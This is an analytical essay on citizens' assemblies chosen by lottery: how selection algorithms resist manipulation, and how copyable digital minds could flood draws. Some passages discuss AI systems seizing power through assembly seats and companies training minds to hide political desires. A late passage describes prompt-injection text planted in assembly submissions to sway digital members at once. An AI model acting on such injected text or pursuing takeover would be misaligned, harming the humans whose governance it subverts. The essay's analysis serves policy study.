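Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called GOLDILOCKS. It looks for the lottery with the lowest value of

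highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance.

Equal chances for everyone would score 2. The honest draw in the climate example scores about 6, because 50 ÷ 10 is 5 and 10 ÷ 9.6 is just over 1. In most of the real assemblies Baharav and Flanigan tested, GOLDILOCKS came close to the best possible result for both the highest and the lowest chances. Its guarantee against cheating is strongest when every combination of characteristics in the pool is common. An impostor who claims a rare combination may still gain a lot.

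de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, start from a different idea. Their method, MAXENTROPY, makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. An organiser could get the same result by drawing 100 volunteers at random, checking the quotas, and starting again until a draw passed. That would take far too long, so the program counts the valid panels and uses the counts to pick one. It managed this for 78 of 86 real assemblies and failed on those with unusually many quotas.

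De Azevedo and Gölz compared four methods on the 47 assemblies where all of them worked:

| Method | What it aims for | Average lowest chance | Average highest chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGACY | Any panel that meets the quotas | 2.1% | 87.6% |
| LEXIMIN | The highest possible minimum | 8.0% | 97.5% |
| GOLDILOCKS | No very low or very high chances | 7.7% | 95.8% |
| MAXENTROPY | Equal chances for all valid panels | 3.4% | 90.9% |

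The last column is the most worrying for anyone who hopes that a lottery will keep money out. Under each method, at least half of the assemblies had a volunteer whose chance of selection rounds to 100 percent. This can happen when the pool contains barely enough people of some kind that the quotas require. A sponsor who could predict which kind could put forward a volunteer of that kind who would be almost certain to get a seat.

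MAXENTROPY gives up some fairness to individuals (its average minimum is 3.4 percent) in return for more varied panels. When de Azevedo and Gölz hid one set of quotas, such as age, from the methods, LEXIMIN often had no chance of meeting it because it chooses among so few panels, while MAXENTROPY always has some chance. A variant keeps the individual chances from LEXIMIN or GOLDILOCKS and makes the draw as random as possible otherwise, but it is slow and finished for only about half of the 86 assemblies.

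MAXENTROPY makes it harder to guess which people will sit together on a panel, and supporters of random selection also hope that unpredictable panels will be harder to bribe. But a company that places its own people in the pool mainly cares how likely each of them is to be selected, and the most favoured volunteers are still very likely to be selected.

### What it costs to place one person

In a plain lottery for k seats among n volunteers, each volunteer has a k/n chance of a seat, so a sponsor needs n/k volunteers to win one seat on average. With 1,000 volunteers and 100 seats, that is ten people. Climate Assembly UK would have required about 16. Three would have been enough for the smallest of the ten assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues studied, which had 70 volunteers for 24 seats. Three are also enough in the climate example if they are willing to lie about being doubters.

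A draw from a whole nation is much harder to infiltrate. For one of Guerrero's legislatures, with 450 members drawn from 260 million adults, a sponsor would need about 578,000 recruits in the pool to expect one seat. This is difficult if the sponsor has to find separate human beings, but that would not be necessary with minds that can be copied.

Most assemblies fall between these extremes, because organisers choose whom to invite but not who accepts. Suppose that a country has 50 million adults and 3 percent of them would accept an invitation to a 100-seat assembly. The seats are then in effect drawn from 1.5 million people, and a sponsor would need about 15,000 supporters, scattered around the country and ready to accept, to expect one seat. If everybody accepted, the sponsor would need 500,000. Sending more letters doesn't change these numbers, because it makes each supporter more likely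 to receive one but also enlarges the pool in which they compete.

The sponsor could spend less by finding people after they have received their letters, either by advertising for them or by asking its employees whether anyone has received one. It would then need only ten of the 1,000 volunteers, as if the pool had been open to everybody.

Ten sponsored people would have about a 35 percent chance of getting no seats, and even if they got one, a single vote in a hundred rarely decides anything. To expect ten seats, the sponsor would need a tenth of the pool. Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than money, since the sponsor could promise to pay only those who are drawn. If each person has a 1 percent chance of telling a journalist, there is about a 90 percent chance that ten people will all keep quiet, but among 15,000, somebody is practically certain to talk.

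### Members who drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members never arrive. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) collected data from 3 American and 22 Canadian assemblies and found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less secure housing and those with the least education dropped out more often. They suspect that lost childcare, transport problems or a sudden shift at work affect people with few resources more.

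Dropouts can tilt an assembly towards the better-off even after a fair draw. Suppose 30 of 100 members rent their homes and 70 own them, and 20 percent of the renters and 5 percent of the owners drop out. The renters' share falls from 30 percent to about 27 percent.

Organisers usually keep alternates ready, but must choose them before they know who will be missing. Some pick a complete second panel, and others add a few extra people from groups where they expect dropouts. Assos and colleagues estimate each member's chance of dropping out from past assemblies, simulate many possible sets of absences, and pick the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In their tests, this gave better representation with fewer alternates. But the method needs good records of past dropouts, and it doesn't give the remaining volunteers equal chances of becoming alternates.

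Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2026) propose building the protection into the first draw by choosing a panel that should still be representative after some members drop out. An earlier version of their paper, *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025), examines how this robustness trades off against accurate representation and equal chances of selection.

Replacements also need supervision. No improvement to the original draw would have stopped the Irish recruiter who filled seven of them through personal contacts.

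### Public draws, audits and compulsory service

Organisers can hold the final draw in public. The organisers of a Michigan assembly converted LEXIMIN's lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and used lottery machines to pick the three digits during a live broadcast. Volunteers could look up how many panels they were on, and someone on 47 had a 4.7 percent chance of being selected. Flanigan et al. (2021), in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, prove limits on how much fairness can be lost in converting a lottery to such a list. MAXENTROPY is harder to present this way because it spreads probability over so many panels. With 1,000 volunteers, a list of 10,000 panels could still change somebody's chance by up to 2.5 percentage points.

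A public draw shows that nobody chose the winning panel from the list, but not that the list was compiled honestly or that the volunteers told the truth. An organiser could put a friend on all 1,000 panels, and a fair draw would still select the friend. The published counts would reveal that a volunteer had a 100 percent chance of selection, but honest methods often produce that result too. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor would have to rerun the calculation with the pool, the quotas and the program.

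Auditors could also check the volunteers' answers. Age and address are easy to confirm, but it is harder to prove that someone has no degree, and impossible to prove that someone doesn't worry about the climate. Flanigan and colleagues suggest dropping quotas on characteristics that strongly affect who volunteers, which would remove much of the reward for lying. In the climate example, though, people who are less concerned about the climate would then get 4 percent of the seats, even though they make up 20 percent of the population.

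Larger pools are a defence with smaller drawbacks if organisers also use a method that limits how high anyone's chance of selection can be. If the pool in the worked example doubled to 2,000 people, including 20 doubters, posing as a doubter would raise an impostor's chance from 4.8 to 23.8 percent, a gain of 19 percentage points, compared with 36 in the smaller pool. Based on their tests, Flanigan and colleagues think that even doubling the usual pool would make cheating substantially less rewarding.

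Paying members well makes the draw harder to cheat, as well as helping poorer people to serve. If better pay raised the share of people accepting invitations from 3 to 30 percent, the sponsor who needed 15,000 supporters would need 150,000. The volunteers would probably also resemble the population more closely, so the quotas would give fewer people the very high chances of selection that make lying worthwhile.

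Compulsory service would do the most to prevent cheating. As Flanigan and colleagues note, American courts can compel jurors to attend, but organisers can't compel members of a minipublic. If they could, they would not need a volunteer pool or quotas. Everyone would have the same k/n chance, and nobody would gain by lying about their opinions. A group with 18 percent of the population would usually get between 10 and 26 of 100 seats. This is less exact than a quota, but it would also hold for groups that no quota had listed.

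Each exemption the state accepted would reduce the benefit, because it would change who was left to serve and because people who wanted to avoid serving could claim it falsely. A three-year legislature would need many more exemptions than a two-week jury.

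## Who gets a lottery ticket when minds can be copied

If digital minds could enter a national draw, a sponsor could make one suitable mind and copy it instead of recruiting hundreds of thousands of people. Admitting only humans would prevent this but would be unfair if some digital minds had a good claim to belong to the demos.

### Whether a citizen has to feel anything

In *Artificial Persons*, the philosophers Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) base their account of political membership on two "moral powers" from Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism*, which treats people who have both as full and equal members of society. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of what makes a life worthwhile. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the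 capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, which is the usual focus of arguments about the moral status of AI. On their account, a system without sentience could in principle be a person.

If sentience were added as a third requirement, someone would have to decide how much is enough. If a shrimp's level were enough, a system could count as a citizen rather than a tool because of a faint experience that plays no part in its reasoning about justice. If the threshold were a human's level, a system that reasoned as well as any voter and could suffer as much as a dolphin would have no say. A sliding scale would weight citizens by how strongly they feel, so people with dulled emotions would count for less than their neighbours. There is also no accepted test for sentience, so the state would be demanding proof from digital minds that human citizens couldn't supply either.

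These are good reasons not to make sentience the entry test, but they give less support to the claim that a system without feelings should share in power. Someone who thinks nothing can go well or badly for such a system will see no harm in leaving it out. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that an agent's ability to choose its own ends deserves respect whether or not it enjoys reaching them, but they accept that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about this.

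They would judge the two powers by behaviour, which is more practical than looking for feelings but easier to exploit. A company can train a system to behave as an entry test requires, and would have a strong reason to if passing brought a lottery ticket. On their view, no current system would qualify, because language models analyse moral questions well but don't reliably act on the answers, and they can't yet pursue an idea of a good life over many years.

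### Emma's claim to a say

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, start from the harm that exclusion would do. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a company called OpenMind builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma thinks much like a human adult. She has to live under laws and economic rules, but she can't vote, own property or sign a contract. The company doesn't let her develop political opinions because they might annoy customers.

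Bradley and Saad call this wrongful disenfranchisement. They conclude that OpenMind couldn't avoid it by appointing an AI welfare officer to defend Emma's interests, because one company has no control over most of the institutions that affect her. They also argue that her treatment would need a justification even if there were only a 1 percent chance that she had interests like a human's.

That last argument is persuasive about cruelty but weaker about political power. Sparing Emma pain may cost money but doesn't reduce anyone's say in government, whereas giving Emma a lottery ticket does. In a country of 100 million people, giving 120 million tickets to systems that turned out to have no interests would cut each human's chance of a seat by more than half.

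In Emma's story, OpenMind uses training to delete her belief that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems. A company that could do this could also delete a belief that AI companies should pay more tax. If Emma later won a seat, the company might in effect have an extra vote without bribing anyone.

### Whether political rights would make a takeover easier

Some people worry that political rights would help AI systems take power from humans altogether. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI systems with more rights would start from a stronger position if they tried to take over, and that humans might also lose influence gradually without any such attempt. But they also argue that systems that could pursue their goals openly would have less reason to deceive people or seize power.

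The balance probably depends on how much power the rights carry. Ten seats out of 500 would give digital minds a public place to argue for their interests, but they would still need 241 other votes to pass a law. With 251 seats, they could legally rewrite ordinary laws without any human votes. But ten seats might not do much to satisfy a digital population that outnumbered humans, so keeping the peace might require giving digital minds more seats than humans felt safe giving them.

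Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to preserve protections for humans. This might work, but humans would then depend on whoever designed those minds' motives for their security. They also ask whether something is wrong with engineering a population to consent to an arrangement.

### Forecasts and state bills

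In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related subjects. The survey counted only computer systems with subjective experience as digital minds. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Most respondents expected companies to be the main producers of digital minds.

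Several questions asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. On that assumption:

- The median respondent expected digital minds to have as much total capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years. This is a measure of how much good or harm could come to them, and it isn't a headcount.
- The median chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would persistently demand civil rights, such as legal personhood or the vote, within ten years was 70 percent.
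- The median respondent expected only 30 percent of citizens to support civil rights for them by then.

Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that already study the subject, and they warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds likely or important. Their forecasts are less useful for predicting dates than for suggesting that the number of digital minds could grow much faster than public acceptance of them. Shiller's estimate of billions of digital minds by 2050, which includes systems that may feel nothing, is just as uncertain. If a country of 100 million people hosted a billion digital minds and gave every person and digital mind one ticket, humans could expect only about 45 seats in a 500-seat assembly.

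Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that a dozen American states have considered bills since 2022 that would deny legal personhood to AI systems. In 2026, a wide range of political and civil organisations endorsed a declaration against granting AI systems personhood and against building systems that would deserve it.

Legal personhood doesn't guarantee membership of the demos, since companies are legal persons but can't vote or serve on a jury. But a system without legal personhood could hardly take a seat in a legislature, so these bills would keep AI systems out of a lottery too. They would stop companies from manufacturing citizens, but they would also exclude Emma along with every chatbot. The declaration's request to developers would avoid that injustice if they all followed it, because Emma would not exist.

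### How copying turns money into seats

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would accept artificial persons but reject simply extending human political rights to them. Rawls assumed that people are similar enough in body and mind that nobody can dominate the rest, and that they need to cooperate to get by. A digital person might live indefinitely on electricity and computing power, restore itself from a backup or work in a thousand places at once. "One person, one vote" also assumes clear boundaries between persons.

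MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that giving one vote to every running AI would give most power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. Their point also applies to giving every mind one lottery ticket. Suppose that a 500-seat assembly is drawn from 100 million humans and any digital minds in the country, and that a company enters copies of a single mind in the lottery, all of which would support the company.

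| Copies entered | Share of tickets | Seats they can expect | Chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9.1% | 45 | Practically zero |
| 50 million | 33.3% | 167 | Practically zero |
| 100 million | 50% | 250 | 48% |
| 110 million | 52.4% | 262 | 85% |
| 120 million | 54.5% | 273 | 98% |

Luck makes little difference in a draw this large, so a small majority of the tickets almost guarantees a majority of the seats.

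The company could win votes with far fewer copies because they would all vote the same way. Suppose each human member votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way. Ten million copies would then give the company a 98 percent chance of winning, the same as its chance of holding an outright majority of seats with 120 million copies. If each human member were only 40 percent likely to support the company, its chance of winning would fall to about 2 percent. Ten million copies could therefore settle most close questions but not impose an unpopular law.

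The price could be low. Suppose a copy costs $1 a day to run and must exist for the ten days the register is open. The first expected seat would take about 200,000 copies and cost $2 million. A 98 percent chance of a majority would take 120 million copies and cost $1.2 billion, about a tenth of the projected spending on the 2026 midterms. A company that already ran that many copies as secretaries and shop assistants would pay almost nothing extra.

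### Seven rules for issuing tickets

The table compares what 120 million like-minded copies could expect under different rules, if there were no other digital minds. The one-year wait, the limit of one million and the 50 reserved seats are only examples.

| Rule | Seats for the copies | Cost in fairness | Loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ticket per mind | 273 | Humans' chances fall by more than half | Make more copies |
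| One ticket shared by an original and its copies | Almost none | Copies that have grown apart still share a ticket | Alter each copy slightly |
| Tickets weighted by difference, with humans exempt | Almost none | Digital minds count for less if they resemble each other | Add differences that don't affect votes |
| One-year wait | None at first, then 273 | Short-lived minds never qualify | Put the copies to paid work while they wait |
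| Limit of one million digital minds | Up to 5 | The state decides who may reproduce | Buy up the permits |
| 50 reserved seats | 50 | A digital mind may have a far smaller chance than a human | Fill the digital pool with copies |
| Proof of personhood | None | No digital mind can enter | Pay humans to enter and follow instructions |

### Sharing one ticket among copies

Shulman and Bostrom expected that if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". They suggested that the creator of the duplicates might, for example, have to share one vote with them. If a lottery followed the same rule, an original and its 999 copies would share one ticket, and each would have a thousandth of a human's chance of a seat.

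*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) gives a reason to see this as fair. We hold people responsible for what they did years ago, and two copies of a mind may be more alike than a person's younger and older selves. Copies might therefore share some rights and responsibilities. The paper's examples are intellectual property and reputation, which are easier to share than a seat in an assembly.

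Sharing also works less well in a lottery than in an election. A thousand copies with a thousandth of a vote each could all vote, and their disagreements would show in the result. In a lottery, one copy would take the whole seat and the other 999 would get nothing, even if they had spent ten years in different jobs and come to disagree with it. A thief could also deliberately cut a mind's chance of a seat by 99.9 percent by making 999 unauthorised copies of it.

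Human parents don't lose half their vote when they have a child. Shulman and Bostrom can reply that children take years to raise and often reject their parents' politics, so people don't have them to win elections. Their test for any such rule is whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. If humans could copy themselves, we would probably accept some version of a rule that splits a person's vote among the copies.

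A rule that copies must share their original's lottery ticket is harder to apply to a company that makes digital minds, because the company has no ticket of its own to share. Lawmakers could treat the company's first model as the original and make every copy share that model's ticket. The company would then have a reason to sell a million slightly different models, so that each would count as an original and get its own ticket.

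### Near-copies

Suppose the company gives every copy a different name, a different sense of humour and a few invented childhood memories, but leaves its views on company tax alone. If the law treats only exact copies as one mind, all 120 million get full tickets. If it treats everything descended from the same model as one mind, it may group very different minds together. For example, a cleaner and a banker might have assistants that began as the same model but have since spent ten years learning from different people. Separate owners don't guarantee independent minds either. On the website Habermolt, AI agents representing different users tended to write similar opinions.

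A more flexible rule would give minds less weight the more they resemble each other. Pollsters use a formula of this kind when they interview people from the same neighbourhoods, whose answers partly repeat one another. For a group of N minds with an average similarity of s, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, it would be:

number of tickets = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × s)

With a similarity of only 0.01, 120 million copies would get about 100 tickets between them. Ten million copies would also get about 100, so making more would add almost no tickets.

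But humans resemble each other too. If their average similarity were also 0.01, all 100 million of them together would get about 100 tickets. A company with ten million copies could then expect half the assembly, far more than the 45 seats it could expect under one ticket per mind. Exempting humans solves this but gives up the idea of one rule for everyone.

Somebody would also have to decide which similarities matter. If the rule compared memories or personalities, the company could vary those cheaply. If it compared political opinions, the state would have to examine what each digital mind believed and give less power to those that agreed. No democracy gives trade union members less of a vote because they agree about wages. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object to a sentience test because a liberal state shouldn't make people's rights depend on an inspection of their inner lives, and the same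 objection applies here.

### Minds that split and merge

Caviola and Saad's respondents noted that parallel copies, merged or erased memories and dormant copies would make digital minds hard to count. Shiller considers tying each individual to its hardware, but the same hardware can run separate models. A rule of one ticket per machine would also give more tickets to anyone who bought many cheap machines.

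A mind that could split and merge could split into a thousand copies the day before the register closed, collect a thousand tickets and merge again after the draw. If three of its copies won seats, the assembly would have to decide whether one mind could hold all three. Taking two of the seats away would be sensible if the copies had lived apart for a day, but harder to defend if they had lived apart for twenty years and merged for reasons unrelated to the lottery.

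Backups cause a different problem. An owner could delete a member halfway through a term and restore a version saved before the hearings began. If the law treats the backup as the same person, the owner can erase the member's memory of any evidence that changed its mind. If the law treats it as a different person, the owner can remove any member by deleting it. The assembly could forbid owners to delete or restore a member during its term, but to enforce the ban it would need control of the computer that ran the member.

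A government could keep a public register of every digital mind's origins and treat related minds as one ticket-holder until a court ruled that they were separate. This would be an arbitrary legal line, as the voting age is, but it could be easier to manipulate. People can't easily change their date of birth, whereas a company could decide how many digital minds to make, when to split them and what records to keep.

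### Waiting periods

Countries already make most immigrants wait before they can become citizens. A similar wait for digital minds would stop anyone from creating millions just before a draw. If copies cost $1 a day and had to run for a year before they qualified, 120 million of them would cost about $44 billion, compared with $1.2 billion to run them for ten days.

The law would have to specify whether the year is measured in calendar time or in the mind's own time. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least a thousand times faster than human brains, so a mind could live through a year of its own time in under nine hours. Using calendar time would avoid this, but an owner could then pause the copies for most of the year and pay almost nothing. Requiring the copies to run continuously would close that loophole for everyone except companies that already had them at work, which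 probably have the most to gain from a friendly assembly.

A one-year wait to enter the lottery could also be very unfair. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase old minds often and replace them with newer versions. If most digital minds lived for less than a year, the wait would exclude most of them, including those with the strongest reason to want laws against erasing them.

### Limits on copying

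Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the making of such minds. Earlier, they had imagined humans making a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, and expected that societies would then restrict reproduction, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond that covered the child's needs or by issuing a limited number of permits.

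A bond favours the rich. At $10,000 per copy, a company that wanted one expected seat would have to set aside about $2 billion. It would eventually get the money back, so at 4 percent interest the bond would cost it about $80 million a year, compared with $2 million for the seat without a bond. A large technology company could still afford the $80 million, but an ordinary digital mind that wanted one child might not be able to raise $10,000.

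Permits would cap the digital population. If the state issued one million and the company acquired them all, it could expect only five seats. The state could allocate permits by lottery and forbid their sale, so that wealth didn't decide who got them. But a government that controls how many digital minds exist can also keep an unwelcome minority small, and few people would trust a government with that power over humans.

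Some people would make copies illegally. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that these copies might have less political power than other minds of equal moral status, to remove the incentive to create them. This would punish copies for something their creator did, but giving them full lottery tickets would reward the creator. Bostrom and Shulman also note that minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal may not fear individual punishment, so the law might have to punish their creators.

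Enforcement would be intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman think the state would need a way to monitor any privately owned computer that could run a digital mind. They propose an AI inspector that could search a machine, report any crime and forget everything else it had seen. Without some form of inspection, a company could hide its copies until a more sympathetic government offered them an amnesty.

### Reserved seats and proof that someone is human

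Reserving a fixed number of seats for digital minds would prevent copying from increasing their collective power. If they held 50 of the 500 seats, humans would keep 450 however many copies anyone made. Organisers already use quotas for age or region, but not to stop a group's share from growing with its numbers.

If there were 900 million digital minds, each human would be 81 times as likely as a digital mind to get a seat. Shulman and Bostrom are reluctant to favor humans over digital minds just because the latter run on computers, and they compare such privileges to discredited forms of discrimination. But they think a lasting privilege for humans might be defensible as a compromise. They note that societies already protect groups with expensive needs, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

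Even with reserved seats, an owner could gain more of the digital seats by copying minds. A company that owned nine-tenths of the digital minds could expect 45 of the 50 seats, leaving five for minds without a rich owner. Organisers could instead give one ticket to each family of related minds. If there were 1,000 such families, a company with 120 million copies of one mind would hold one ticket in 1,000. To expect 45 seats, it would have to develop about 9,000 new families and persuade the registrar that they were unrelated.

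The human draw would need protection too, because digital minds could pose as people online. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, 2020) proposes a way to prove that an entrant is human without checking their identity. People in different places would gather at the same time in closed-off areas. After a deadline nobody else could enter, and an organiser would scan one code from each person who left. Each person would get one anonymous digital token, which would expire at the next event. Observers could count the people and compare the total with the published list of tokens, so a dishonest organiser couldn't easily invent thousands of extra participants.

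Ford designed these tokens for online democracy, and the suggested uses include juries chosen by lottery, so this remedy needs less adaptation than the others. It relies on each human having only one body, which can be in only one place at a time. Illness, work or distance could keep some people away, and a company could pay token-holders to do whatever its AI told them if they won a seat. But the company couldn't multiply its human entrants by copying software.

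Used alone, Ford's method excludes every digital mind, however strong its claim. It would work better as the entry rule for the 450 human seats, with a separate register for the other 50. This combination seems the hardest to flood with copies, though it requires a lot of trust in whoever decides whether two digital minds are unrelated.

### Separate assemblies

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitution or deal with each other more like separate peoples. With separate assemblies, nobody would have to decide how many digital minds equal one human. Each assembly could draw its own members by lot, and laws affecting both populations would need approval from both assemblies.

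A company that filled the digital assembly with copies couldn't pass such a law without the humans' agreement, but it could block any law it disliked. Limiting the digital assembly to laws about digital minds would reduce the damage, but many laws would affect both humans and digital minds. For example, a cap on the electricity that data centres may use would lower household bills and might also force owners to switch off some of the minds running there.

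## Resource gaps that remain when humans and digital minds sit together

Suppose a country has agreed on how to distribute lottery tickets, and a fair draw fills a 500-seat assembly with 450 humans and 50 digital minds. No company could buy a seat, because the lottery breaks the link between resources and selection. But members may still have an owner, or opinions that somebody designed, and some may be able to do far more with a seat than others. Such differences are usually modest among humans, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would no longer assume they are modest once artificial persons take part.

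Nobody has held a citizens' assembly of humans and digital minds. Philosophers have published arguments about how people might own, design and speed up digital minds, and researchers have run experiments on AI agents that act for people. Any conclusions about a mixed assembly are inferences from that work or from comparisons with human landlords, employers or parents.

### Members who depend on an owner

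A digital member needs chips and electricity, and whoever pays for them can threaten to switch it off. People have faced milder versions of this threat. Until Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958, landowners could check how their resident workers voted. The economists Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found that, after the reform, support for the right-wing parties landowners favoured fell in places where such workers were common. American law forbids employers to fire people for serving on a federal jury.

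A secret ballot would protect a digital member less than a human one, because an owner with access to its memory could look up the vote. The owner could also change the member's goals. Bostrom and Shulman expect that electronic interventions could reprogram a digital mind's goals directly, and that experiments on exact copies could reveal its psychological weak points. Lobbyists who want to persuade a human member can test their messages on focus groups, but a company could try a thousand arguments on a thousand copies of a digital member overnight, then send a lobbyist with the one that worked best.

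The obvious protection is to move digital members onto public computers that their owners can't access. If each mind cost a dollar a day to run, 50 of them would cost about $55,000 for a three-year term. The state would have to keep paying to run them after their term, since a member who expected to return to its owner would have a reason to please that owner. This would still be cheap, since after thirty years the 500 former members would cost about $180,000 a year.

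Isolation wouldn't stop every threat. The owner might still run other copies of the member and threaten to delete them, much as a gangster might threaten a juror's family. The state would also gain the power the owner lost, and a government that runs its critics' minds could slow them down or edit them. Dividing control of the machines between a court and the assembly would make such abuse harder.

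Bostrom and Shulman suggest another safeguard, in which a saved earlier version of a mind examines later changes and can veto them. A version saved on the day of the draw could help expose tampering during the term, but it would probably approve of any loyalty the mind's maker had installed before then.

### Preferences built in by a maker

A company that creates digital minds that sincerely believe in low taxes on data centres doesn't need to control them after they are selected for an assembly. Shulman and Bostrom compare engineering a mind's preferences with raising children, noting that parents routinely teach their values, but many people would object if parents instilled the same values by editing genes.

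Two differences arguably make the digital case easier to defend. Programmers have to give a mind some preferences, because there may be no natural default. A designed mind might also have no hidden desires that conflict with those its makers chose. These are reasonable points about whether the maker wrongs the mind, but they don't show that other citizens should accept the maker's choices as votes.

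One company could shape the opinions of most of a digital population, whereas children of rich families inherit theirs from many different parents, and some of them rebel. If minds shaped by the company made up 60 percent of that population, they could expect about 30 of the 50 digital seats. If those 30 always voted together and the other 470 members were each equally likely to vote either way, the company's side would win about 91 percent of the time.

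Makers could also keep some subjects from coming up in an assembly. Respondents to the survey by Caviola and Saad pointed out that developers may train systems not to express a desire for rights, much as the company imagined by Bradley and Saad keeps Emma out of politics. A digital member trained this way might never ask the assembly to debate when an owner should be allowed to delete a mind.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests minimum standards for the design of sentient digital minds. These might require that a mind can express its interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that it wants to leave its current circumstances. Such standards would help when a mind is prevented from saying what it thinks, but not when it sincerely agrees with the wealthy, since a mind that honestly favours low taxes could meet all of them.

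A more direct remedy is to limit each maker to five of the 50 seats, which wouldn't require anyone to judge a member's opinions. But filling the seats would then take at least ten independent makers, and a large company might split into several small ones.

### Members who vote alike

Even digital minds from ten different makers might not hold ten independent views. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on questions such as whether one statement follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct. In the main test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

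Kohli measured the overlap with the formula pollsters use for respondents who resemble each other. In the main test, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. For people, the figure ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions.

The average correlation between two models' mistakes in that test was 0.39. If the mistakes of 50 digital members were equally correlated, those members would cast 50 votes but provide only about 2.5 independent judgements, and adding more members could not raise this above 2.6. Human members might also give too much weight to unanimous agreement among the digital ones. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time.

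Shared mistakes about language are different from shared political interests, and digital minds that had lived apart for years might differ more than these models did. But the result counts against relying on a mixture of suppliers, since the models in Kohli already came from one. Human parties also vote as blocs, though their members' affiliations are usually public.

Similar members are also easier to manipulate together. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that changes the behaviour of an AI system that reads it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses data from a deliberative experiment in the United Kingdom to examine such attacks on AI systems that draft a group's consensus. The attacks' success depended on how opinions were divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. A lobbyist could put such text in a written submission to the assembly. Human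 members would probably find it odd, but it might work on many digital members at once.

### Speed and helper agents

Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind could pay for more hardware to think faster, and that up to a point the cost would rise roughly in proportion to the speed. A person who spent 20 minutes on each of the 1,600 or so submissions that British Columbia's assembly received would need 13 working weeks to read them all. A mind that ran a thousand times faster would need 32 minutes.

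Members who think faster have an advantage in preparing for meetings, because they could draft more amendments, check more precedents and work out a separate argument for each undecided colleague. Their speed gives them no extra votes and does not make a meeting go faster when members take turns to speak.

Helper agents would add to these gaps. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish between having access to AI agents at all, having good ones and having many. They compare running many agents in parallel to directing a workforce, but note that the benefits may diminish sharply when the agents are very alike. Similarly, in human politics, a minister with a whole department often faces an opponent with a few assistants.

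People may not notice when a weaker AI model represents them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. In two of the four markets, each employee had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one of these markets and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

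Simulated buyers with weaker agents also did worse in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), paying roughly 2 percent more. Haggling over a bicycle is a poor model of lawmaking, and these gaps came from differences between AI models, not between digital minds and humans. But they suggest that an assembly couldn't rely on complaints to reveal unequal bargaining, because a human member who got a bad bargain on an amendment might be satisfied with it. The deliberative polls in which richer people didn't dominate offer little reassurance, because no participant could think a thousand times faster than another.

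*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions remedies that others have proposed for unequal agents, including a baseline service for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar capability. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", which would treat access to a good enough AI agent as one of Rawls's primary goods, the all-purpose means that people need whatever their aims. This guarantees a minimum but allows some people to have much more. A minimum may be enough for shopping, but Rawls gave politics special treatment because it has limited space. An assembly that can pass only a few laws a year also needs an upper limit on this access.

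An assembly could fairly easily set equal limits on its members' resources if its digital members ran on public machines. It could give every member the same number of assistants and the same computing budget for research. It could also run digital members at about human speed and pause them overnight. Otherwise, a member that thinks a thousand times faster than a human could gain almost two years of extra thought in the 16 hours between sessions.

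Bostrom and Shulman offer some support for such limits. They think freedoms of speech and thought may need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, and compare this to campaign finance laws that restrict billionaires' speech. The US Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning about campaign spending in *Buckley*, so American judges might also reject it as a reason to limit thinking speed.

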